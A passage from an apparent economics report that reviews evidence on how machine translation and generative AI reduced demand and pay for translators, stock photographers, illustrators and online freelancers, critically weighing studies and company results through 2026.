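Translators' employment has grown, but it might have grown faster without machine translation. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) estimates the difference by comparing parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate to different degrees after it became a phone app in 2010. The full study (Llanos-Paredes and Frey) covers 695 local labor markets. It measures adoption by how often people in an area search for Google Translate on Google, which Frey calls "regional interest in Google Translate" in an essay about the work.

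Translator employment grew more slowly in places with more interest in Google Translate. A secondhand summary, Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), reports that employment growth fell by 0.7 percentage points for each 1 percent increase in use. At that rate, a 1 percent increase in use would reduce a city's translator employment growth from 5 percent to 4.3 percent.

Simply comparing places could be misleading. A city with many recent immigrants may search more for Google Translate and also hire more interpreters, which would hide any harm from the software. A city with a shrinking export industry might need less of both human and machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also use an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people in an area use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. The estimate relies only on the differences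 in use that this variable explains. They found a negative effect this way too, and ran placebo regressions, which look for an effect in places or periods where there should be none. Data can never fully prove that the variable affects jobs only through Google Translate, and the method depends on that assumption.

Frey estimates that without machine translation, about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023. People often misread this as the number of translators who lost their jobs. If a city had 100 translators in 2010 and 130 in 2023, but would have had 150 without machine translation, the study counts 20 missing jobs, even if nobody was dismissed. As with the girls who grew up after a telephone cutover, most of this loss fell on people who would have become translators later.

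If the estimate is comparable with the official count of 78,300 jobs in 2023, there would have been about 106,000 jobs without machine translation. That would be a large reduction, about a quarter, but it happened over thirteen years, which is far too slow to count as abrupt displacement.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes used job advertisements to study demand for language skills in other occupations. Demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese grew noticeably less where people used machine translation more. Frey says the effect was weaker in computing and engineering. A count of translators would not show these changes. For example, if a hotel stops asking for receptionists who speak German, part of the receptionist's job has been replaced, but the job still exists.

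### Do Google searches measure adoption?

Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation software company Bureau Works, thinks the study misunderstands the industry. In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, a post by Gomes on the company's website, he argues that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while large companies buy most professional translation through long-term contracts. He adds that agencies seldom advertise because they already have networks of freelancers, and that some of the missing jobs may have moved abroad. Bureau Works sells software to those companies and agencies, so it has an interest in an optimistic view of the industry, but the objection about searches is reasonable.

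His point about advertisements doesn't affect the main result. According to the Coconote summary, the employment figures come from the American Community Survey, in which residents report their own occupation, so freelancers are included whether or not anyone advertised the work. Offshoring could explain slow growth nationwide, but it could explain the differences between places only if foreign translators took more work from areas where people searched more for Google Translate.

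Searches are a rough measure of what businesses do, but random error in such a measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, and would not normally create a harmful effect where none exists. A more serious problem is that translators can work for distant clients. If an agency in Boston replaces a freelancer in Denver with software, Denver loses the job even though the software was adopted in Boston. Work could also move from one area to another, which would appear in the comparison as a loss in one place even if the national total had not changed. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the figure of 28,000.

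*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* reaches a similar conclusion without using search data. It studies a large freelance platform around the time Google introduced neural translation, which Plausibly Exogenous (2024) dates to 2016 and 2017. The number of translation deals fell considerably for the languages that the new system covered, and standardized work declined more than creative work. This design also has limits, since a platform's customers are probably more sensitive to price than a company with a long-term contract. But it ties the loss to the improvement in Google's software much more directly than regional searches can.

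### Text that nobody had paid to translate

Machine translation now produces far more text than translators ever did, and most of that text probably replaced no translator's work. The best evidence comes from a study of eBay by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In 2014 eBay introduced its own statistical system, which translated Latin American shoppers' searches into English and the titles of matching items into Spanish. The researchers compared American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with their exports to other countries, before and after the system was introduced.

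The number of items sold to those countries rose by 17.5 to 20.9 percent relative to the others, depending on the period. The published version of *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Management Science, 2019) lowers the estimate to 10.9 percent. Even that is large for such a modest improvement in translation. eBay had previously used Bing Translator, and language experts judged 84.4 percent of Bing's translations of common searches to be correct, compared with 91.4 percent of the new system's.

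Human translators had never done this work and could hardly have done it. The system had to translate a search within milliseconds. At 15 cents a word, a 12-word title would cost $1.80 to translate, a fifth of the price of a $9 item, and the seller would have to pay whether or not the item sold. In the 2018 version, the increase was indeed larger for items under $10 than for those costing $200 or more. The project also created a little work for people, because eBay had language experts correct some of the output to improve the system.

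*Breaking the Language Barriers?* gives a similar example from finance. When Google Translate added a language, American analysts made more accurate forecasts for companies with substantial business connected to that language. Some banks might have paid for a few of these translations, but not many would have paid to translate an analyst's everyday reading.

Low prices therefore created much new demand for translation, as they had for typesetting after the Linotype. Compositors benefited because every added newspaper page needed a machine operator. Software can translate an added eBay listing without a translator, so most of the growth in demand did not benefit translators.

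The change at eBay also took effect within months, while AT&T needed two or three years to prepare each city for dial service. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that little else had to change for eBay to benefit, and that most uses of machine learning need more reorganization and take longer.

### From translating to post-editing

Many translators still have work, but they now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Post-editing requires much the same knowledge of both languages, but clients pay less for it because they expect it to take less time.

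Published rates are rough. *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Hult, 2026), a mailing-list message that passes on a Boing Boing article, gives 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation. It also says that post-editing pays 50 to 70 percent of the old rate, but its prices work out to 33 to 50 percent. Rates vary a lot between languages and subjects, so these figures show at most that the rate per word has often fallen by about half.

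Whether a lower rate reduces a translator's income depends on how much faster they can work. A translator who completes 2,500 words a day at 20 cents a word earns $500. At 10 cents, the same income requires 5,000 words. If careful correction allows only 4,000, daily income falls to $400. The client also needs fewer translators, because four can now do work that used to take more than six. A translator who still works full time but earns $400 a day has been displaced in this report's sense, as the bottle blowers were when they accepted lower piece rates, but employment counts would not show it.

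Employees' pay has been hurt less. Their median pay rose by 20 percent between 2018 and 2025, but consumer prices rose by about 28 percent, so its buying power fell by roughly 6 percent, after rising by about 11 percent between 2004 and 2018. These figures again include interpreters and exclude the self-employed, who are more exposed to falling rates per word.

Translators themselves report much worse effects. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, over a third of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had lowered their income. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, an article on the Financial Times' Chinese website, reports that many agencies stopped paying people to translate. It contrasts translators with experienced software developers, who now spend more time on judgment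 and dealing with colleagues. The translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describe their work as a craft, and the study concludes that language models encourage a view of translation that devalues their judgment.

### What different buyers will accept

Raw machine translation is good enough for a shopper who needs to know what a cheap phone case is and whether it fits, because a mistake wastes only a few dollars. Errors matter much more in legal translation. A 2023 article quoted by Chemjobber (2023), a blog about jobs in chemistry, describes a translator, Leon, whose clients still pay for human work because errors can be expensive. Some of her documents go to courts or government agencies that require an expert's signature. Even in this protected market, according to the blog, wages had been stagnant for a decade.

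Chemjobber adds the example of a Chinese patent. Google's translation was good enough for most of it, but the reader found the most important detail only by looking up individual characters. No translator was paid, although the text was technical and accuracy mattered. Checking took little effort because the reader knew which detail was important and could check it alone.

Medical texts vary in the same way. A clinic can probably use a machine to translate its opening hours, but a wrong dose on an instruction sheet could injure a patient. Most states also require certification for court interpreters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rules like this keep a person involved even after software becomes accurate enough, although a certified person may spend less time on each document.

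Marc Eybert-Guillon began translating in 2017, when neural translation was already spreading, and founded a video game translation company in 2020. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* presents him as one of many translators who routinely competed with AI long before ChatGPT. His company is evidence that some publishers were still paying human translators several years after neural systems arrived. Game makers' standards probably depend on the text, since a joke that falls flat can do more harm than a mistranslated menu.

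Members of the Society of Authors, which represents many book translators, reported widespread losses, even though literary translation should be among the safest kinds of work because readers pay for the style as well as the information. The losses may have been in commercial work, which some of these translators also do. Some publishers may also accept a lower standard than translators expected, especially for books where the plot matters more than the prose.

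Some buyers may even accept translations that don't meet their own needs. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), companies, freelancers and others complained that clients use machines to cut costs even where the output is substandard. These respondents compete with the machines, so they are not neutral judges. But a client who can't read the language may not notice the errors, and so may switch to worse translations without knowing it.

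### Did the decline speed up after 2022?

Self-employed translators and interpreters seem to have lost work faster since ChatGPT appeared. The official count of translator and interpreter jobs fell from 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025. The self-employed share fell from 32 to 28 percent, so the number of self-employed fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, or 17 percent, while the number of employees hardly changed. Rounding in the published shares alone means the true fall could be anywhere from 15 to 20 percent. At 17 percent every two years, self-employment would fall by 38 percent in five years, which is fast but not abrupt by this report's definition. Translators on one online platform took on 9.0 percent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, according to *AI and Jobs* (2023).

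There is no sign of an acceleration among employees. Their number fell between 2018 and May 2023, only six months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose slightly by 2025. The pandemic may have caused part of the fall by reducing demand for interpreters. Slator reports that median pay fell by 6 percent in 2021 and rose by 9 percent in 2022, so a change over one or two years is weak evidence of a trend. The Bureau's survey also pools answers collected over three years, so a sudden drop would take longer to show up.

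Freelancers are easier to drop than employees, because a company can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone. In the 2025 European survey, machines were involved in more than half of professional translation work, and almost one in four freelancers was thinking of giving up freelancing. Three out of four language companies considered the downturn a lasting change in the industry. According to the survey, which mostly covers small firms and freelancers, larger companies were suffering less, and firms offering interpreting and audiovisual services were reportedly thriving. This makes it more likely that interpreting is holding up the American totals.

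Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, found similar worries when they surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Lost work was common, and respondents generally reported shifting toward post-editing. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 52.8 percent were not and 17.8 percent were undecided. Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed the survey, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. The survey also missed anyone who had already left the profession and the association. The true losses might therefore be larger or smaller than the answers suggest.

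Almost half of the Quebec respondents had worked as translators for at least 21 years, and only 2 percent for less than three. Of the 48 who could supervise a student placement, 23 said AI had made them less willing or unwilling to do so. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects about 6,000 openings a year for American interpreters and translators, mostly to replace people who leave, and a small rise in total jobs to 75,400 by 2035. Its forecasts for this occupation have been too optimistic before. In its projections based on 2016, it expected 80,300 jobs by 2026, but in 2025 there were 6,400 fewer than that.

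## What happened to stock photographers when cheap photographs, and then generated images, arrived?

Unlike translators, who lost work to software, stock photographers first lost work to other photographers. Stock photographs are taken before a customer needs them. For example, a photographer takes a picture of a woman filling up her car, and an agency sells the right to use it to any newspaper, company or blogger who wants it. From about 2000, new websites sold such pictures, many taken by amateurs, for a few dollars or less. This business was called microstock, and it involved no automation. Image generators, which produce a new picture from a written description, became widely available in 2022.

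Microstock is a direct test of part of the claim, because its pictures were far cheaper than traditional stock photographs and the early sites had few good ones. It can't show whether buyers will accept work done by a machine.

### From hundreds of dollars to a few

Until the 1990s, agencies mostly sold rights-managed licenses, where the fee depended on how the customer would use the picture. Jim Pickerell, a photographer who wrote the trade's price guide, reports that in 1989 the typical fee was $2,750 to use a picture in a full-page advertisement in a publication with more than three million copies, and $200 to run one on a quarter of a page beside an article in a small magazine. The photographer normally received half the fee (Pickerell (2020), in *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators*).

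A royalty-free license lets the customer pay once and use the picture for almost anything, as often as they like. These licenses began in the early 1990s with CD-ROMs that cost about $300 and at first held about 300 pictures. The files were too small for most large advertisements. Photographers received only 20 percent of each sale, so a photographer with one picture on a disc earned 20 cents per disc sold. Later in the decade, customers could search for single pictures online and download them immediately, and the price per picture rose again.

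In 2006 Getty Images, the leading agency, charged an average of $536 for a rights-managed picture and $292 for a royalty-free one. Customers were already moving to the cheaper royalty-free pictures, which made up 63 percent of those Getty sold that year. According to Pickerell, more and more customers found them perfectly satisfactory.

Microstock grew out of an exchange among graphic designers, who uploaded their own pictures and let others use them for free. A few entrepreneurs then built sites, including iStockphoto and Shutterstock, that charged a small fee. Photographers received less than 50 cents per download. The sites took several years to collect enough usable pictures to affect the rest of the industry. In February 2006, Getty bought iStockphoto to gain some control over this part of the market.

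Getty tried to keep its main prices at their 2006 level, but it lost customers to microstock and began to cut prices in 2013 or 2014. In the 2017 sales records of a few major photographers, Pickerell found that 55 percent of licenses sold for less than $10, but the 8 percent that sold for at least $200 brought in 78 percent of the revenue. Some customers were still paying hundreds of dollars for a picture more than a decade after Getty bought iStockphoto.

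Getty also sold many more licenses. It sold 1.7 million in 2006, and Pickerell's figures imply between 4.5 and 9.7 million in 2017. The range is wide because he gives an average price of $29, but his price bands imply an average of about $62. The extra sales did not make up for the lower prices. He believes Getty's annual revenue from these licenses, not counting microstock, fell from $634 million to less than $280 million.

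### What an old photograph still earned

Pickerell's best-known figure is that a rights-managed picture was worth about 2.5 percent as much in 2018 as in 2007. He calculated it for the owner of a collection of wildlife photographs, which he had valued in 2007 for a legal dispute. Twelve years later, the owner wanted to donate the unchanged collection and needed a new value for tax purposes (Pickerell 2019, *How The Value Of Stock Photos Has Declined*).

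Both times, he divided Getty's revenue from rights-managed pictures by the number of such pictures in its collection, then took the photographer's share. The 2007 valuation used Getty's figures for 2006:

| | 2006 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from rights-managed pictures | $325.9 million | $58.8 million |
| Rights-managed pictures in the collection | 973,933 | 6,445,565 |
| Revenue per picture | $335 | $9.12 |
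| Photographer's share | 40% | 30% |
| Photographer's earnings per picture | $134 | $2.73 |

He then reduced the $134 by a fifth, to $107, because pictures of wildlife usually sell less well than pictures of people. The $2.73 is about 2.5 percent of $107. But he did not make the same reduction for 2018, and leaving it out of both years gives 2.0 percent.

The 2018 revenue figure is Pickerell's estimate, because Getty no longer published its sales. He believed the whole collection earned about $280 million, and he assumed that rights-managed pictures brought in 21 percent of this because they made up 21 percent of the collection. Even if they earned twice that amount, the average picture would have kept only about 4 percent of its earlier value, so an error of this size doesn't change the conclusion much.

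The bigger difficulty is that earnings per picture can fall without any drop in demand. Getty's rights-managed collection was 6.6 times as large in 2018 as in 2006, so the average picture would have earned 85 percent less even if customers had spent the same total on the collection in both years. Many of the new pictures may rarely have sold, which would lower the average without hurting a photographer whose older work was still popular.

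Pickerell's own earnings avoid this problem. He had about 800 pictures with several agencies and had added none since about 1995. They earned him about $67,000 in 1997, $20,000 in 2007 and $1,473 in 2018. The first drop, about 11 percent a year, happened mostly before microstock mattered, as the pictures aged and royalty-free licenses spread. If his earnings had kept falling at that rate, he would have made about $5,300 in 2018. He made more than 70 percent less than that, so something after 2007 sped up the decline. This is only one collection, but most of the Getty photographers he spoke to had also lost at least 90 percent of their 2006 income, even though they had added many new pictures.

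Microstock was only one of several changes in these years. Digital cameras removed the cost of film and processing, so amateurs could take and upload thousands of pictures for almost nothing. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 forced many customers to use the cheapest pictures they could find. Paul Melcher, replying to Pickerell's 2020 article, adds that a magazine that used 10 or 20 photographs in a printed issue needed far more for its website but had no more money for them. The price per picture would probably have fallen even without amateur sellers.

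Getty also signed more and more customers to annual contracts with unlimited downloads. Some licenses under these contracts came to only 11 cents, which exaggerates how cheap photographs became. These customers download every picture that might suit a project and choose among them later, so they pay more than the license figure for each picture they use.

Whether the substitution was abrupt depends on which market you count. On Pickerell's figures, Getty's rights-managed revenue fell by an average of 13 percent a year, just fast enough to halve it in five years. But many of those customers moved to royalty-free pictures, which human photographers also took. Revenue from the two types of license combined fell by about 7 percent a year, while the number of licenses sold rose. So the clearest loss was in pay, and these figures don't show how many photographers left the trade.

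Much of that loss was on pictures that stock photographers had already taken, as lower prices reduced the return on them. The photographers had often paid for models and travel themselves and expected to earn the money back over many years. A glass blower who lost his job, by contrast, had been paid for every bottle he had blown. One photographer who commented on Pickerell's article had made nearly $1,000 a month from Getty about ten years earlier. By 2020 she had 2,400 pictures there and barely reached the $50 minimum for a monthly payment.

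### When one marketplace admitted AI images

Photographers were therefore already earning very little per picture when image generators arrived. The best evidence on what happened next comes from one of the largest stock image marketplaces, which offers almost half a billion pictures and videos. In December 2022, it let artists start selling AI-generated images if they labeled them. For legal reasons, it barred AI images from markets where pictures contain brand names.

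This rule created a natural experiment, which Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, use to estimate the effect of AI. They treat each search keyword as a market and compare the markets that admitted AI images with those that did not, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without dial telephones. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates:

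| Estimated effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active non-AI artists | −23% | −29% |
| All images sold | +39% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | substantial fall | −28% |
| Quality of images | +2% | +10% |

In both versions, the market grew while non-AI artists fared worse. But estimated growth in sales more than doubled between versions, and estimated growth in the number of artists almost halved, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

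The 2026 estimates imply that AI images added more sales than they took from other artists. A market that used to sell 100 images a month would now sell 182, of which 110 would be AI images and 72 would not. AI images would have replaced 28 sales by non-AI artists and added 82 new ones. This calculation is rough because it combines two separate estimates, but the result resembles translation, where software also did most of the additional work.

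The non-AI artists who stayed seem to have sold about as many pictures each as before, since the number of artists and the number of sales fell by almost the same percentage. But production of non-AI images fell by only 15 percent, so each remaining artist uploaded about 20 percent more images for about the same number of sales. Some of the artists who stopped selling non-AI images may have switched to AI instead of leaving the marketplace.

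In the 2025 version, non-AI production fell much more in markets for pictures without people than in markets for pictures with people. Artists need written permission from any recognizable person in a picture they sell, which may be harder to arrange for an AI-generated face. AI also entered small markets more heavily than large ones, and some of them switched almost completely to AI. However, the 2026 version finds that AI images tend to resemble one another and that non-AI artists responded by making more unusual pictures.

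The comparison works only if AI images had little effect on the markets without them, which may not be true. An artist who gave up on pictures of mountain lakes could start photographing a well-known brand of running shoe, which would raise production and perhaps sales in the markets without AI. The study would then overstate how much non-AI artists lost overall.

### The same price for both kinds of image

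The marketplace charged the same price for every image, both before and after it admitted AI images. Customers paid a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, so an AI image was no cheaper than a photograph and arrived no sooner.

Buyers in the study got no discount on images labeled as AI-generated, so it can't show whether they would accept worse pictures for a lower price. The study's measure of quality, which predicts how well an image will sell, also rose. Many AI images don't seem to have been inferior, at least for these customers. The saving went to the artists, who could write a description instead of arranging a photo shoot. As with the Owens bottle machine, production became much cheaper, but the price to buyers didn't fall as much.

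The study also doesn't count the sales lost when customers stopped buying stock images and generated their own. If a tenth of all customers cancelled their subscriptions for this reason, and they had bought all kinds of pictures, sales would fall by a tenth both in markets with AI images and in those without, so comparing the two would show no effect. The true loss to photographers could therefore be much larger than 28 percent.

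### Did customers leave to make their own images?

The loss of these customers should show up in the accounts of Getty and Shutterstock, though many other things affect their sales. Both also sell images and related data to companies that train AI. This income depends on a few large deals, so it doesn't measure demand for photographs.

Shutterstock's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 33 percent lower than a year earlier, but more than half of the drop came from data, distribution and services. Revenue from content, which is mainly the licensing of images and other material, fell by 19 percent. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier:

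| Quarter | Content revenue | Data, distribution and services | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | −11% | −19% | −5% |
| First, 2026 | −12% | −47% | −8% |
| Second, 2026 | −17% | −16% | −11% |
| Third, 2026 | −19% | −76% | −16% |

The first three rows use results Shutterstock (2026) published in February, April and August, and the last uses secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). Content revenue for all of 2025 rose 4 percent, but only because Shutterstock had bought Envato, another supplier of creative material, in July 2024. If Envato is included in both years, revenue from subscribers fell 5 percent.

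The decline has sped up. Shutterstock's customers downloaded 19 percent fewer items in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a rate that would halve the business in a little over three years. Content revenue per download stayed at about $1.75, whereas after microstock arrived, prices collapsed but customers licensed more pictures. At that price, most customers can't save much on each picture by generating it. Those who left for AI may have cared more about getting exactly the picture they wanted, or may already have been paying for an AI service.

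It is unclear how many of the lost subscribers left for AI. Shutterstock blames weak new customer acquisition and does not name AI as the cause. It was also cutting costs, and spent 16 percent less on sales and marketing in the second quarter than a year before. In the same quarter it paid $35 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission investigation into how it signed up subscribers and handled cancellations. If it made cancelling easier as a result, it could have lost subscribers who already wanted to leave.

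Getty did much better. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue from creative images, which are used in advertising and design, fell by only 2.6 percent, while revenue from editorial images, which show news, sports and celebrities, rose by 9.2 percent (Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Subscription Revenue Rises as Subscribers Fall* (2026)). Part of that rise may be temporary, because the soccer World Cup began in June. Licensing revenue as a whole grew by about 2 percent, but Getty's total revenue fell by 2.5 percent because its other revenue, which probably includes data sales, dropped from about $16 million to $5 million.

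Getty's count of annual subscribers fell 25 percent, from 321,000 to 240,000, partly because Getty ended a free trial at iStock in June 2025. The higher number covers the twelve months before the trial ended, and the lower number covers the twelve months after. Revenue from annual subscriptions rose 7.1 percent, so the lost subscribers can't have been paying much. Getty also cut some of its marketing and received fewer visitors from search engines, and it has not said how much each change contributed.

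AI may have caused part of the drop in visitors. In StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, points to AI's growing effect on how the company finds customers through search. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of using a search engine may never see a link to iStock. Getty would lose that sale because of AI even if the person never generated a picture.

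Getty and Shutterstock probably differ so much because they have different customers. More than 40 percent of Getty's revenue comes from annual contracts with large customers, and nearly all of that revenue renews. Large companies may care more about knowing where a picture came from and having the legal right to use it. Getty also earns about 42 percent of its revenue from editorial images, compared with about 3 percent at Shutterstock in 2025. A newspaper can't use an AI image of a goal because it has to show the real one. Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* also places the damage from AI at the cheap end of the market, where customers want generic pictures and are "not too fussy".

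Getty filed for bankruptcy on October 21, 2026, but this is weak evidence that AI destroyed demand for photographs. Getty blamed court judgments of more than $200 million, debt payments of about $239 million a year, and the failure of its $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock. It told the court that the trends at iStock and among advertising agencies "would not alone have necessitated" the filing (Schrader (2026), in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*). Its accounts support this explanation, though a company in bankruptcy has reason to make its business sound healthy. In the second quarter, Getty earned $62.3 million before interest, taxes and certain other costs, compared with an interest expense of $57.3 million. It also told photographers that their royalty rates would not change.

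Getty abandoned its merger with Shutterstock in July after Britain's competition authority required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business. The authority had provisionally found that the merger would harm competition in British editorial images but not in ordinary stock images. This finding fits the view that buyers of editorial images have fewer alternatives.

In his 2020 reply to Pickerell, Melcher predicted that AI images would be good enough within five years and that nobody would then need stock photographers or agencies. He was roughly right about the technology, but Getty still earned $127 million from creative images in the second quarter of 2026. Shutterstock's decline is much closer to what he expected.

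### Illustrators and comic artists

Image generators also compete with people who draw. Pixiv is a website where artists post drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) study what happened there after a prominent image generator launched. Most artists already on the site did not adopt AI as their main tool, and the study looks at this group.

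Illustrators posted significantly fewer drawings after the launch, while comic artists cut back less. A comic needs the same characters in the same style from one panel to the next, which was hard to get from a generator. The quality threshold is higher for comics because a small change in a character's face that would hardly matter in a single picture could spoil a story.

Two further findings make it more likely that AI caused the decline. Viewers bookmarked fewer illustrations after the launch, and illustrators who drew characters from series popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, reduced their output more than others. A general loss of interest in posting would not obviously explain this difference.

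Posts on Pixiv are not the same as paid work, so the study can't be used to measure how much income illustrators lost. Attention on the site can help an artist earn money elsewhere, such as from commissions, but some of the missing drawings might never have earned anything. If viewers could look at both kinds of picture for free, price can't explain the change. AI users could produce images much faster than people could draw them, and those images competed for the same viewers.

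Illustrators who faced more competition from AI began to avoid tags common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of series. Comic artists may have less protection now than just after the launch, because newer generators keep a character more consistent from one image to the next.

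## How fast did demand for freelance work and homework help fall after ChatGPT?

Freelancers on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr compete with generative AI for paid orders, so their losses should be easier to measure than those of illustrators who post drawings on Pixiv, and should appear sooner. A client posts a job, such as writing six product descriptions, freelancers bid for it, and the contract ends when one of them delivers. A client who uses ChatGPT for the next job has no notice to give, no severance to pay and no office to reorganize, and so can stop hiring at once, which AT&T could not do before a cutover. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* recommends looking at these platforms for effects that ordinary employment statistics may miss.

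### The first ten months

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent relative to the others, and their earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Designers and artists had almost identical declines after image generators appeared earlier in 2022.

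The 2 percent figure is probably too low. It comes from a formula that approximates a percentage only when the numbers are large, and most freelancers start no jobs in most months. The share of writers who started at least one job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth. Those who still found work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these results imply that the number of jobs fell by roughly 14 percent. The data also leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

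Many of these people were not earning a full living on the platform. The average freelancer in the study started a job there once every two or three months and earned about $200 a month.

Job posts fell further. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected nearly 1.4 million posts from another large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared posts for work that AI could plausibly do against posts for data entry, video and audio services. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts had fallen relative to this comparison group by 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development, and 10 percent for engineering. After the image generators arrived, posts fell 18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modeling.

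The study's averages imply that writing posts in a typical country fell by almost 40 percent after ChatGPT, while data entry posts, the comparison group, fell by about a fifth. AI may have caused part of the fall in data entry, in which case the comparison understates AI's effect on writing. But as few as a quarter of posts on the platform led to a hire, so some of the missing posts would not have led to paid work.

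Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups of skills. They called a group substitutable if someone without expertise could use ChatGPT to do the work about as well as a freelancer, and complementary if only an expert could do the work properly but ChatGPT would at least halve the time. They labelled the remaining groups unaffected.

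By September 2023, posts for substitutable skills were 24 percent lower than if they had followed the trend for unaffected skills. Much of that gap arose because posts for unaffected skills rose by 17 percent. The paper reports that posts for substitutable skills fell by 7 percent, but its coefficients imply a fall of about 11 percent. Posts for complementary skills showed no clear change overall, although posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

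The definition of "substitutable" limits what the study can show about inferior work. If ChatGPT's output was about as good as a freelancer's, clients lost little by switching. None of the three studies measured the quality of what clients used instead.

### Short jobs and new freelancers

Teutloff and colleagues found that most of the loss was in short jobs:

| Expected length of job | Change in substitutable posts, relative to unaffected ones |
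|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% |

Only the first estimate is statistically clear, but the pattern makes sense because a client can paste a request for one blog post into a chatbot. A six-month contract to run a company's blog also involves choosing subjects, interviewing staff and remembering what the company has already said.

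Experience gave freelancers little protection. In the substitutable groups, job posts for novices fell by 17 percent and those for veterans by 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Hui and colleagues found that writers and designers with strong records lost at least as much as others, possibly because they charged more and did not cut their prices much, so clients saved more by replacing them.

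In complementary skills such as programming, job posts seeking novices fell by 15 percent relative to unaffected work, while posts for experienced people held steady. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI helped companies' junior staff do work that the companies used to send to freelancers. If so, novice freelancers lost entry-level work, as girls did when the switchboards closed.

Clients did not clearly cut the budgets they offered for substitutable work, but each post attracted about 22 percent more applicants. *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), the published version of the job-post study, also finds more competition, and finds that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. Average pay would rise if the lowest-paid jobs disappeared, even if no one got a raise.

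### Faster losses in 2026

The early studies cover models that are now far out of date. The decline at Fiverr, which specializes in small orders, has since sped up. In the third quarter of 2025, its marketplace revenue was 2.0 percent lower than a year earlier, and active buyers were down 11.7 percent (Fiverr, 2025). By the second quarter of 2026, marketplace revenue was down 15.5 percent and active buyers were down 21.9 percent, to 2.7 million, according to CTech. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, blamed rapid adoption of AI. He may have preferred that explanation to admitting management mistakes, but the pattern of losses supports him. Transactions under $1,000 fell by more than 10 percent, and writing and translation by more than 24 percent, according to Webull (2026).

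Upwork has lost much less. Its active clients fell from 855,000 to 794,000 in the year to September 2025 (Upwork 2025), and to 763,000 by the second quarter of 2026. Total client spending that quarter was only 3.6 percent lower than a year before (PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*). The company said AI was taking over simple jobs sooner than it had expected, but it had classed only about 10 percent of spending as especially exposed.

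The size of the orders probably explains much of this difference. The average Upwork client spends $5,230 a year, compared with $368 for the average Fiverr buyer. Both averages have been rising, partly because small customers are leaving. For example, if ten buyers spend $100 each and one spends $3,000, the average is $364. If five of the small buyers leave, the average rises to $583, even though nobody is spending more.

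AI may also save the most time, relative to the price, on small orders. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days, and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Sixteen of the 30 said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 of those 16 used AI themselves.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses company payment records from Ramp, the spending-management firm where Stevens works. More than half of the businesses that bought from freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. Ordinary turnover could explain much of this. If a fifth of customers left every year for reasons unrelated to AI, about half would be gone after three years. Total spending on these marketplaces began to fall only in the third quarter of 2024, almost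 two years after ChatGPT's release.

Stevens also estimates that the companies most dependent on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. A less dependent group spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the time employees spent on prompts and corrections, so the true savings were smaller.

### Are clients still buying work that AI could do?

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients request on Upwork, and concludes that there is no simple pattern of substitution. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers.

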